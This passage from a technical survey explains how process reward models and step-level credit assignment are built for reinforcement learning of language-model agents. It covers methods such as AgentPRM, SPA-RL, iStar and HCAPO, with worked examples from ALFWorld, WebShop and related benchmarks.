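The averaging in the second stage changes few of the targets, because two rollouts share a state only if they have been identical up to that point. Choudhury notes that far fewer states were visited more than once. When a state-action pair occurs only once, its target is the discounted outcome of that single rollout. Most of a successful rollout's turns therefore get a high label whether or not they helped, much as in GRPO. The model also averages over histories it can't distinguish. If two of three such histories led to success, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 2/3 for all three. The quality of the scores thus depends on which situations the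 model treats as alike.

In the fourth stage, as in InversePRM, the agent learns from ranked pairs of its own responses through online direct preference optimization. The KL penalty keeps the agent close to the previous round's agent rather than the original, because the reward model was trained only on the previous agent's rollouts and becomes less reliable as the new agent moves away from it. Over three rounds, the agent's success rate in ALFWorld rose from 64.9% to 88.1%.

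Ranking actions depends only on the differences between their scores, so Choudhury also tried training the model to predict which of two actions had the higher estimated Q-value. Each training pair came from the same state and had estimated Q-values at least a set margin apart. With 70,000 rollouts, the two versions performed about equally well. However, the ranking version had much less data because it could use only states with more than one recorded action, so the result doesn't show which training target would be better with equal data.

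### Choosing the best of several actions

The process reward model can also help after training. In best-of-N selection, it picks which of $N$ drafted actions the agent runs at each turn. Choudhury varied $N$ from 1 to 32 and found that increasing it helped early agents much more than later ones. With 16 candidates, the gain was about 10 percentage points after the first round of training and about 3 after the third. This is partly because the later agents had less room to improve. They had also already been trained to produce high-scoring responses, so choosing among their drafts by score made less difference.

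### Xi and colleagues' AgentPRM

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, use the same name for a different method. Their model also predicts Q-values, which they call the promise of an action. They add a second term to the loss for progress, the change in the Q-value from one turn to the next. Write $q_t$ for the model's score at turn $t$ and $\hat q_t$ for the label. The loss per turn is then

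$$\tfrac12\,(q_t - \hat q_t)^2 + \beta\,\big[(q_t - q_{t-1}) - (\hat q_t - \hat q_{t-1})\big]^2,$$

with $\beta = 1$ in the experiments. When actions have deterministic effects and the only reward comes at the end, the change in the Q-value equals the advantage.

Suppose the labels for going to the microwave and heating the mug are 0.60 and 0.85. A model that predicts 0.70 and 0.95 is 0.10 too high both times but gets the change of 0.25 right, so its progress loss is zero. A model that predicts 0.70 and 0.75 has errors of the same size, but it predicts a change of only 0.05, which adds 0.04 to its loss. The second term thus discourages errors that hide the difference between a useful turn and a useless one.

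Xi and colleagues motivate the progress term with an agent that has to leave a web page and log in before it can post a comment. They argue that promise alone undervalues this detour. But a correct Q-value would be high for opening the login page, because it already includes everything that happens later. The progress term adds no information to the labels and has an effect only because real models don't fit them perfectly.

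### Labels from the model's own predictions

The bigger practical difference is in how Xi and colleagues obtain the labels. They use temporal-difference learning, in which the model's own scores for later turns stand in for repeated rollouts. They begin with the change in score at each turn, with the outcome $R$ taking the place of the score at the last turn $T$:

$$\delta_t = q_t - q_{t-1} \quad (t<T), \qquad \delta_T = R - q_{T-1}.$$

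(Read literally, the published formula adds the outcome to the model's score for the last turn, which would count success twice.) Generalized advantage estimation then adds up the present change and later ones, giving each later change less weight:

$$\hat q_t = q_{t-1} + \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The last turn's label is simply the outcome. These formulas leave out discounting, and $\lambda$ is 0.95 in the experiments.

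In the last three turns of a successful rollout, the agent heats the mug, goes to the cabinet and puts the mug in. If the model's score was 0.4 before these turns, 0.5 for heating and 0.6 for going to the cabinet, the changes are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the label for heating is $0.4 + 0.1 + 0.095 + 0.361 = 0.96$. If the agent had dropped the mug on the last turn and failed, the label would be 0.05. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the two labels would be 0.65 and 0.40. A lower $\lambda$ makes labels depend less on the luck of one rollout, but more on scores that may be wrong, especially early in training.

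Rearranging the sum shows how much of each label comes from the outcome:

$$\hat q_t = \lambda^{T-t}R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1}\lambda^k q_{t+k}.$$

Xi and colleagues allow six turns in WebShop, so even on the first turn the outcome makes up at least 77% of the label ($0.95^5$). In their environments with a 20-turn limit, that share can fall to 38%.

PPO trains its value model on labels of this kind. *T2SPO* (2026) lists ArCHer and Turn-PPO as methods that learn such value models over an agent's turns. According to Choudhury, ArCHer's results are limited to small GPT-2-type models.

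### What the scores improved

Xi and colleagues tested their scorer in WebShop, in BabyAI, where an agent follows instructions in a grid world, and in TextCraft, where it crafts Minecraft items from ingredients. The scorer guided a beam search that kept the eight most promising states at each turn and tried eight actions in each. The table gives success rates for a 3-billion-parameter agent, except in BabyAI, where it gives average rewards.

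| Scorer | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (cloned agent, no search) | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Outcome model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Step model, each turn labelled with the outcome | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Xi and colleagues' model | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

With 90 to 100 test tasks per environment, the lead of about 20 points in WebShop is too large to be luck, but the lead in BabyAI is too small to be meaningful. The third row labels every turn with the outcome, which is the same as setting $\lambda = 1$ and leaving out the progress term. Comparing against it suggests that two modest changes to the scorer's training, lowering $\lambda$ and adding the progress term, make a large difference in two of the three environments. Removing only the progress term lowered results, so at least part of the gain comes from it.

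The paper's headline figure is that the model is over eight times more compute-efficient than the baselines. This counts the compute for running the agent, not for training the scorer. In this test, the agent makes up to 64 complete attempts at a task, and the attempt with the highest score counts. Averaged over the three environments, the baselines needed about eight times as many attempts to do equally well. An attempt's score is the model's score for its last turn, whose training label was the outcome itself, so the figure measures how well the model identifies successful attempts after they are finished. The beam search is the better test of the scores for intermediate turns.

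Both tests need an environment that can run several versions of the same task, unlike Choudhury's best-of-N selection, which runs only one action per turn.

The savings in labelling are smaller. Xi and colleagues found that Monte Carlo labels required 1.9 times as many tokens as their own in WebShop, 2.8 times as many in BabyAI and 1.5 times as many in mathematics. Their labels also gave better results in the same beam search: 76.0 against 70.5 in WebShop, 89.8 against 88.3 in BabyAI and 73.4 against 70.1 in mathematics.

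The Monte Carlo baseline was weaker than it had to be, though. It used hard labels, which marked a turn as good if any of its 16 continuations succeeded, so a turn with only a 10% chance of success was labelled as good 81% of the time. Averaging the same 16 results would have kept far more information without any extra rollouts. The Monte Carlo labels also covered the turns of just one rollout per task, compared with 16 for the temporal-difference labels, so the model saw fewer kinds of situation. The comparison shows that temporal-difference labels can be good and take little compute, but not that they are better than a well-made Monte Carlo estimate.

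Xi and colleagues also trained agents with PPO on their model's scores and report steadier improvement than with the baseline scorers. The reward was again only the score for the last turn, so the experiment provides little evidence about rewarding individual steps.

### Splitting the final reward among the turns

Another approach, return decomposition, trains a model to predict each turn's contribution to the final reward. Training requires only that the contributions add up to that reward. *RUDDER* (2018) introduced the approach for reinforcement learning in general, before language-model agents.

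Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *SPA-RL*, applied this to agents. They clone an expert first and let the cloned agent make ten rollouts of each training task. They then put a small neural network on top of a 3-billion-parameter language model, which reads the history up to turn $t$ and outputs a contribution $\hat c_t$. The loss for a rollout is

$$\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat c_t - R\Big)^2.$$

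Zhang says the method adds negligible overhead because the added network is small, but the underlying language model still has to process every turn.

If the contributions in a successful three-turn rollout are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, they add up to 0.8 and the loss is 0.04. The error is the same for every turn, so the loss pushes all three contributions up equally. A single rollout therefore doesn't show which turn deserved the credit. The model can learn this only from differences between rollouts, such as when heating the mug is common in successful ones and rare in the others.

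Even many rollouts may not settle the question. Suppose the whole task is to take a mug and heat it, and that after taking the mug the agent either heats it and succeeds or walks away and fails. All of these splits fit both outcomes exactly:

| Split | Take the mug | Then heat it | Then walk away | Total if heated | Total if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the end | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
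| Half for taking the mug | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty for taking the mug | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The agent learns nothing from the top row that it wouldn't learn from the outcome reward. The middle row is useful because the agent gets credit as soon as it picks up the mug. An agent that judged each turn only by that turn's reward would learn from the bottom row never to touch the mug. The loss is zero in all three cases, so which split the model learns depends on its architecture and how training proceeds. Dividing the reward equally among all turns is another possible split, and *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) proposes a method between equal division and a learned split.

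If the contributions add up to the true outcome, the way they are split among steps doesn't change the total for each rollout, so the best policy stays the same. Wang, Leong and colleagues make a similar argument by treating each contribution as a change in a potential. However, the contributions here replace the outcome reward, whereas ordinary potential-based shaping adds to it. If the model overestimates the total for some kind of failed attempt, the agent can therefore get more reward by failing in that way.

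Their full reward also includes 0.5 points for every action the environment can execute. Attempts in their ALFWorld setup can last up to 20 turns. Ignoring discounting, an agent that succeeds in eight turns earns 5 points (1 for success and 4 for valid actions), while an agent that takes 20 valid actions without finishing earns 10. A repeatable bonus like this can change which policy is best, though the experiments trained for only one pass over the data, which may have been too short for agents to exploit it.

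In those experiments, a 3-billion-parameter agent trained with the combined reward solved 79.1% of the unseen ALFWorld tasks, compared with 73.9% for PPO with the outcome reward. With only the learned contributions or only the bonus for valid actions, it solved 77.6%, so the one-line rule behind the bonus did as well as the learned model. The full method solved only two more of the 134 tasks than either half did, which is weak evidence that the two work better together.

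Wang, Leong and colleagues also replaced their learned contributions with other step rewards. Random rewards and an equal division of the outcome did no better than the outcome alone, so the learned split contains some information. Monte Carlo estimates came second to the learned split. If these estimates were success rates, summing them over several turns causes the problem Jia and colleagues found with Q-values, and this misuse may explain the method's lead.

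Splitting a predicted outcome into contributions from each turn is useful only if the training method keeps the turns separate. Liu and colleagues rebuilt the model with each contribution limited to between −1 and 1. With PPO they used the contributions turn by turn, but with GRPO they added them up for each rollout, which left only a prediction of the outcome. When they trained an agent with GRPO on this predicted total alone, its success rate rose and then fell while the predicted reward kept rising.

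### Rollouts, restarts and stale labels

All these methods need an agent that sometimes succeeds. If every rollout fails, every Monte Carlo label is zero, and so is every total that a decomposition has to match, so researchers generally start from a cloned agent. Choudhury also tested two ways to find good actions sooner. In one, half of the agent's practice states came from an expert's attempts. In the other, Choudhury prompted the agent to think of different strategies, then removed this request before training on the responses. After one round, the success rate peaked at 82% with the first method and 84% with the second, compared with 73.9% with neither. The process reward model was the same in all three cases, so its scores were good enough to train a better agent than ordinary practice produced.

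These methods also need to repeat tasks. Monte Carlo labels in the style of *Math-Shepherd* need an environment that can return to any intermediate state, while Choudhury's method, temporal-difference labels and return decomposition only need full attempts from the start. Repeating a task is easy in a simulator, harder on a live website whose stock and prices change, and often impossible when the other party is a customer on the phone.

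Finally, the labels go out of date, because Q-values depend on the agent's current policy. An early agent that usually takes the wrong action after heating a mug might succeed 30% of the time from that point, and a later agent 85%. The ranking of two actions can also change, if one of them leads to success only when the agent has the skill to follow it up. Choudhury therefore collects 10,000 new rollouts and trains a new model in each round. Slightly old scores can still help, as in the best-of-N tests after each round, where the model had been trained on the previous agent's rollouts. Wang, Leong and colleagues train their model only once, on rollouts from the cloned agent, and keep using it while PPO changes the agent.

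*T2SPO* avoids retraining the scorer. It estimates progress with TabPFN, an existing regression model that makes predictions from examples supplied with each query. These examples come from the agent's past successes, and updating them updates the scores. In ALFWorld and WebShop, agents trained this way succeeded more often than the reported GRPO baselines at both model sizes tested. The method still depends on past successes, so it has no close example for an action that has never been part of one.

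## Step scores from model probabilities and from LLM judges

The step scores in the previous section come from how often the agent succeeds after an action. A developer can also score an action by comparing the probabilities that two versions of a model assign to it, or by asking a general language model to judge it. Neither approach requires restarting a task from the middle.

### A score from two sets of probabilities

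Suppose an agent at the microwave heats the mug with probability 0.50 before reinforcement learning and 0.73 afterwards. Training makes actions more likely when they tend to earn reward, so the increase is evidence that heating helps. The log ratio turns it into a score:

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model it started from, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The log ratio of a command is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens.

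If training uses a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, this score behaves like an advantage. In each state, the best policy maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1, gives

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}.$$

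Taking logarithms shows that the score equals $Q(s,a) - \beta \log Z(s)$. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective shows that $\beta \log Z(s)$ is the maximum of the objective. This maximum is the KL-penalized value of the state, $V(s)$, so the score is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$.

In the mug task, suppose heating has a Q-value of 0.85 and walking away has 0.35, the reference model chooses each half the time, and $\beta = 0.5$. Then $Z = 0.5 \times (e^{1.7} + e^{0.7}) = 3.74$, and the state's value is $0.5 \ln 3.74 = 0.66$. The trained agent heats the mug with probability $0.5 \times e^{1.7}/3.74 = 0.73$. Heating scores $0.5 \ln(0.73/0.5) = 0.19$, which equals $0.85 - 0.66$, and walking away scores −0.31. An ordinary advantage would average zero over the agent's own choices, but these scores average about 0.06 because the value includes the KL penalty. That offset is the same for both actions, so it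 doesn't affect their ranking.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this result for environments with unpredictable replies. Earlier work treated the log ratio as the reward itself, which is correct only if the agent's action fully determines what happens next. The score depends on the state and the action but not on the environment's reply, so opening a drawer scores the same whether or not it contains a mug.

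The proof assumes that training has reached its optimum. Oh and colleagues argue that the result also covers methods that clip each update instead of using a KL penalty. But clipping only limits how far the policy moves and does not lead to the formula for $\pi^*$ above, so for those methods the log ratio is at best an approximate advantage.

### Scores from models that already exist

Developers of open models often publish both a finished model and the base model it came from. Oh and colleagues compute the log ratio for such pairs, call it the "progress advantage", and use it to score completed attempts without further training. In their main test, an agent attempts each task eight times, and they use the score to choose which attempt counts. The table gives success rates in percent for the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B. The tasks are function calls (BFCL), shopping (WebShop), office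 work (AgentDojo) and airline customer service (τ²-bench).

| How the attempt is chosen | BFCL | WebShop | AgentDojo | τ²-bench Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, always taking the likeliest token | 42.5 | 21.0 | 94.8 | 60.0 |
| At random from the eight | 38.5 | 26.4 | 89.0 | 64.8 |
| ThinkPRM-14B, trained to check mathematics | 40.0 | 33.0 | 88.7 | 58.0 |
| Progress advantage | 42.5 | 42.0 | 91.8 | 72.0 |
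| Perfect choice | 48.0 | 49.0 | 94.8 | 78.0 |

The score works well for shopping and customer service. On the other two sets, it does no better than a single attempt without random sampling, which takes about an eighth of the compute. A smaller Gemma model shows the same pattern.

These figures are also optimistic, because Oh and colleagues report the best of 25 ways to combine token scores into a score for the whole attempt, chosen separately for each model and benchmark on the test tasks themselves. With one fixed rule, the method's average rank among eight worsens from 1.5 to 2.4, though it still comes first. In a second test, where the score predicts whether an attempt succeeded, the average rank worsens from 1.6 to 3.8. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a judge, predicted success in retail customer service much better than the progress advantage did. Given one successful and one failed attempt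 by Qwen3.5-9B, it ranked them correctly 90% of the time, compared with 68% for the progress advantage.

Part of the problem is that a published base model is seldom the model that reinforcement learning started from. Developers usually fine-tune it on demonstrations first, so the log ratio also reflects changes in style and format. Oh and colleagues measured the effect by training their own agent on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and using the score to select one of 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. With the true starting model as the reference, the selected attempt succeeded on every puzzle. With the published base model, the success rate was only 4.1 percentage points higher than with random selection. Using the average of the base and final models' weights as the reference recovered about 60% of the difference.

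In FrozenLake, a game where the intended move succeeds only 80% of the time, even the true reference fell far short of a perfect choice. This is to be expected from an advantage, which gives similar scores to two attempts with equally good decisions even if one slipped into the water. The score is therefore poor at picking out the lucky attempt, which hurts when selecting among finished attempts but helps when deciding which actions to reinforce.

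The only test of individual steps used 184 failed attempts by teams of agents and checked whether the score could locate the decisive mistake. On one of the two subsets, the score performed nearly as well as a model trained for that purpose. Oh and colleagues did not train any agent on the scores.

### iStar: training the scorer alongside the agent

An agent that is still learning has no finished version to compare with. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a second model to stand in for one. Their method, iStar, uses each group of eight rollouts both to train this process reward model, $\pi_\phi$, and to train the agent. The step reward compares the process reward model with the agent that produced the rollouts, $\pi_{\text{old}}$:

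$$r_\phi(s_t,a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

To train the process reward model, they pair a successful rollout $\tau^+$ with a failed one $\tau^-$ of the same task and minimize

$$\mathcal L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb E\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in \tau^+} r_\phi(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{t \in \tau^-} r_\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big)\Big].$$

This is a multi-turn version of direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one text over another. The loss falls as the total step reward of the successful rollout rises relative to that of the failed one. If the totals are 0.3 and −0.1, the difference is 0.4 and the loss is 0.51.

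As in return decomposition, only the totals enter the loss, so the loss doesn't directly determine which turn gets the credit. But the log ratio rules out some bad splits. One split in the earlier two-turn example gave positive rewards both for heating the mug and for walking away. If those are the agent's only options, $\pi_\phi$ can't make both more likely than $\pi_{\text{old}}$ does, because each model's probabilities add up to 1. However, if the agent washes the mug in every successful rollout and in no failed one, the process reward model can fit the outcomes just as well by favouring washing as by favouring heating.

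For the agent's update, Liu, Wang and colleagues subtract the mean step reward of the whole group and divide by the standard deviation. They add the result to the ordinary outcome advantage:

$$A(s_t,a_t) = A^{\text{outcome}}(\tau) + \alpha\,A^{\text{step}}(s_t,a_t).$$

When every rollout in a group fails, the step term still provides a full-sized training signal, even early in training, when the process reward model may have learned little of use.

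The experiments used WebShop and VisualSokoban, a version of Sokoban in which the agent receives images. The table gives success rates for agents with 7 billion parameters, averaged over three training runs. RLOO is related to GRPO and compares each rollout with the average of the others. PRIME gives a learned reward to every token, and GiGPO compares actions taken from the same state in different rollouts.

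| Training | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| GRPO | 80.1% | 85.6% |
| PRIME | 81.5% | – |
| GiGPO | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% | 91.7% |

iStar's lead in VisualSokoban is clear. In WebShop, iStar is 2.4 points ahead of GiGPO, but the standard deviation between runs was 3.9 points for GiGPO and 2.8 for iStar.

The gain also depends heavily on the weight $\alpha$. In single WebShop runs, the success rate was 89.1% with $\alpha = 1$, 79.7% with 0.5 and 78.1% with 2, compared with 76.6% for RLOO alone. The default setting was the best of the seven that Liu, Wang and colleagues tried, so a developer who can't tune $\alpha$ should expect a smaller gain.

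Scoring whole turns also worked better in single runs. Rewarding each token instead lowered WebShop success from 89.1% to 82.0%, and adding the step rewards to the outcome reward before computing advantages lowered it to 81.3%. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* also reports that rewards per turn are more robust than rewards per token.

iStar needs only a ranking of finished attempts, so it also works where no program can check success and the agent never sees the same state twice. In SOTOPIA, a simulator of social conversations, GPT-4o rates from 0 to 10 how well the agent achieved its goal. On the hard scenarios, iStar raised a Llama agent's score from 7.92 to 8.06 when it talked to a copy of itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. The paper describes these gains as 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%.

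Zhang lists iStar's main advantage as not needing an explicit reward model, but the method still has to keep a second language model in memory and train it. This model is usually a copy of the agent's initial model. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that the second model adds little time because rollouts take up most of the compute.

### Judges with and without privileged information

A language-model judge reads a description of a step and returns a verdict. The simplest kind is given the agent's action and only the information the agent had, which is the task, the history and the current observation. A developer can ask the judge for a rating, or have it answer "correct" or "incorrect" and use the probability of "correct" as the score. Oh and colleagues used the second method with ThinkPRM, which goes through a finished attempt step by step, and averaged the probabilities. Attempts chosen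 by the 14-billion-parameter version in the table above had an average success rate of 54.9% over the four benchmarks, compared with 54.7% for attempts chosen at random.

A judge with only the agent's information can score an action before the agent takes it, so it could stop a bad purchase. When the agent is looking for a mug, the judge can assess whether opening a drawer is sensible, but not whether it is the right drawer, because the available information doesn't include the mug's location.

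Privileged information is anything available during training that the agent won't have when it is in use, such as the correct answer, the contents of the drawers or the rest of the attempt. SWEET-RL, a 2025 method, trains a critic that has access to the reference solution, which the agent does not have. The teacher model in *TIPS* also needs the correct answer to score a search.

Suppose the mug is equally likely to be in either of two drawers, and the agent eventually succeeds 90% of the time if it opens the right one first and 70% if it opens the wrong one first. A judge that knows where the mug is can score the action 0.90 or 0.70, depending on the drawer. These scores average 0.80, which is the correct Q-value given what the agent knew. If the judge instead gives the wrong drawer zero because it counts as a mistake, the average falls to 0.45, and the agent could learn to stop opening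 drawers. Privileged information is safe if the judge uses it to estimate the chance of success, but not if the judge grades the action against what an agent that knew the mug's location would have done.

### Scoring actions with the ending in view

Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses the outcome of an attempt as the privileged information. It compares how often the agent takes an action in successful attempts with how often it takes the action overall. By Bayes' rule, for a reward of 1 or 0,

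$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{P(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

Suppose the agent reaches the microwave 100 times. It heats the mug in half of these attempts, with a Q-value of 0.85, and walks away in the other half, with a Q-value of 0.35. On average, 60 attempts succeed, and the agent heated the mug in 42.5 of them. Heating makes up 71% of the successful attempts but 50% of all attempts, so $\rho$ is 1.42, which equals $0.85/0.60$. For walking away, $\rho$ is 0.58.

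The hard part, as *GraphHCA* (2026) points out, is estimating the numerator. The original method trains a separate model for this. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the agent's own model, and call their method HCAPO. In ALFWorld, the agent's normal prompt contains the task, the number of turns taken, the last two observations and actions, the current observation and the permitted commands. For scoring, they add the successful final state. The model writes nothing new. A program reads off the probability it now gives to each token of the response the agent actually wrote, and converts these into a number in four steps:

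1. Average the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, divide by 5 and take the exponential. Call the result $p_t$.

2. Divide $p_t$ by its average over all turns of the attempt, and limit the result to between 0.8 and 1.2. This is the estimate of $\rho$.

3. Multiply by the outcome, discounted by 5% for each turn remaining.

4. Normalize within the group and add the result to GRPO's advantage. In successful attempts, replace negative results of the normalization with zero before adding.

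Suppose the typical token probability, given the hot mug in the cabinet, is 0.60 for washing the mug and 0.95 for heating it. Then $p_t$ is 0.90 for washing and 0.99 for heating. If $p_t$ averages 0.97 over the attempt, the estimates of $\rho$ are 0.93 and 1.02, respectively. Washing was turn 4 of 8 and heating was turn 6, so the discounted outcomes are 0.81 and 0.90, and the products are 0.76 and 0.92. Heating gets more credit, as it should, but more than half of the gap comes from the discount, which would favour any later turn.

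In the second step, Tan and colleagues also depart from the formula by replacing the denominator $\pi(a \mid s)$ with an average over other turns. They argue that the number of possible actions makes the denominator intractable. But the formula uses only the probability of the action the agent took, and the training update already computes that action's token probabilities. The replacement can reverse the ranking of actions. An action that the agent would take almost regardless of the outcome gets a high score, although its true ratio is close to 1. If conditioning on the ending raises an action's probability from 0.1 to 0.3, its true ratio is 3, but it could score below average.

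The trained agents still perform well. The table gives average success rates over three runs. The GRPO and GiGPO figures come from earlier papers.

| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | ALFWorld, 7 billion | WebShop, 1.5 billion | WebShop, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 91.4% | 68.5% | 73.8% |

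HCAPO clearly beats GRPO but scores about the same as GiGPO, which uses no judge. On seven question-answering datasets, the paper reports an average of 48.3% for the 7-billion-parameter agent, compared with 47.2% for GiGPO, but HCAPO's seven individual scores average 47.3%. The borrowed baselines may also be weak. In longer WebShop runs by Liu, Wang and colleagues, plain GRPO reached 80.1% with the same base model, higher than HCAPO's 73.8%.

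It is also unclear how much of the gain over GRPO comes from hindsight. Success rose steadily as Tan and colleagues increased the weight of the whole added term, but they did not test the term with $\rho$ fixed at 1, which would have kept the discount and removed the judge. The discount could also explain why their WebShop agents finish in about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO. The judging takes only about 8.3% of training time.

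### What hindsight misses in failed attempts

In a failed attempt the outcome is zero, so the third step gives every turn a score of zero. The agent that heated the mug and then left it on the countertop gets no credit for heating it. This limitation is serious because equal credit is most harmful in failed attempts.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *TRCA* that 96.5% of rollouts failed early in the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter agent, and 85.6% of groups contained no success. Human annotators and a language model found something useful, such as a valid operation or progress on the task, in 72.2% of the actions in failed rollouts.

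Before training, their method has a language model write a list of conditions for each type of task, covering useful information the agent might uncover, invalid actions, and parts of the task it might complete. During training, a program compares each action and the environment's reply with the list, without using the ending or a judge. The agent receives one part of the reward only the first time it meets a condition. It receives the other part every time, so it could in principle collect that part repeatedly, like the unlimited bonus for picking up a mug. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the WebShop score was 6.0% to 12.6% higher than with the competing methods. Like hand-written rules, though, the list only helps with the kinds of progress written into it beforehand.

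### Does a judge that knows the ending confuse luck with skill?

An agent might buy the first product in WebShop without reading its description and happen to get the right one. A judge that is told the purchase succeeded could justify the decision in hindsight, and training would then encourage the agent to buy products without reading their descriptions.

In the exact hindsight formula, the ratio $\rho$ measures how common an action is among all successful attempts, so it doesn't depend on whether this particular attempt succeeded. Walking away from the microwave has a $\rho$ of 0.58 even in an attempt that later succeeds. But a language model that has just read a successful ending may not reproduce this ratio, because it could assign higher probability to whatever actions led to that ending.

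Tan and colleagues found a different error in a cleaning task. Their judge readily identified the final cleaning action as important but sometimes gave low scores to the walking and door-opening that made it possible. When they averaged each turn's score with the next turn's, the 7-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose from 91.4% to 96.9%, while the smaller agent's hardly changed. They measured only how well the trained agents performed, not how close the scores were to true advantages, so their results don't show how often the judge rewarded a lucky mistake.

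HCAPO limits the damage by keeping GRPO's advantage and adding hindsight to it. But GRPO also gives full credit to a careless purchase that happened to succeed, and the fourth step prevents the judge from reducing that credit in a successful attempt. The judge can only give the purchase less extra credit than other actions.

### Does a model overrate its own steps?

HCAPO uses the same model to choose actions and to score them, so the scores may favor the model's own choices. Oh and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether an attempt succeeded. One of their baselines, which selects the attempt in which the model was most certain of its words, had an average success rate of 29.0% for Gemma and 51.5% for Qwen, compared with 33.1% and 54.7% for random choice.

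Dividing by the average over the attempt removes inflation that affects all turns equally, and multiplying by the outcome prevents the model from earning credit for a failed attempt whose actions it scored highly. Neither operation corrects uneven inflation, such as higher scores for turns with more predictable wording. Tan and colleagues also count an action as redundant if its average token probability in hindsight is 0.9 or lower, and report that such actions became rarer during training. But training often raises the probabilities a model assigns to everything it writes, which would lower this count even if the agent wasted as many steps as before.

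Comparing with a reference model is a stronger correction, because wording that is likely under both models cancels out. In one customer-service conversation, the trained model's own probabilities gave low scores to correct tool calls, probably because such strings are rarer than ordinary prose, while the log ratio between the two models gave them positive scores. The log ratio from a pair of Gemma models also predicted the success of two Qwen agents in the airline tasks about as well as the agents' own model pairs did, so the tendency of a model to give its own wording high probability can't explain most of the log ratio's success.

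A model that judges its own steps can also be too strict. In Li and Shi's experiment, the copy of the agent's model wrongly flagged some actions that followed the rule. It had to answer a narrow question about a stated rule, which leaves less room for bias in its own favour than asking whether a step was useful.

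## How learned step scores err

A Monte Carlo label records how often the agent succeeds after a step. Developers often use it to judge the step itself, and the label can then be wrong in two ways.

Suppose the agent in the mug task puts the cold mug in the cabinet and has a 30% chance of noticing the mistake, taking the mug out and heating it. At least one of eight continuations then succeeds in 94% of cases ($1-0.7^8$), and the hard label used in *Math-Shepherd* marks the mistake as a correct step, which is a false positive. A false negative occurs if a search agent looking for a novelist's birthplace retrieves the right passage but confuses the birthplace with the place of death in every continuation. The search then gets a label of 0, although it was correct.

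### Labels from rollouts, judges and people

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, studied these errors at length in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They distinguish a process reward model, which should judge whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts eventual success. Neither example above has to be an error if the score is treated as a value estimate. A soft label of 0.3 for the misplaced mug would be accurate, and the search has a Q-value of 0 for an agent that always misreads the passage. A developer needs Q-values to compute advantages for training that agent, but needs to know whether the step is right to stop a bad purchase or score other agents.

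The researchers labelled the same 860,000 samples twice, once using eight continuations per step and once using a 72-billion-parameter language model as a judge. They trained a scorer on each set of labels and a third on PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset that Lightman and colleagues collected. They tested the scorers mainly on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. Its F1 score combines how often a scorer finds the first error in flawed solutions with how often it passes flawless ones.

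| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy when choosing the best of 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The first two rows differ only in the labels, but the comparison with human labels also involves different solutions and a different number of them. The scorer trained on Monte Carlo labels was the best of the three on the easiest problems. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, it found the first error in only 12.1% of flawed solutions and passed only 54.4% of flawless ones, compared with 22.3% and 95.4% for the scorer trained on the judge's labels. It may have rejected so many flawless solutions because the model that wrote the continuations often failed on hard problems even after a correct start.

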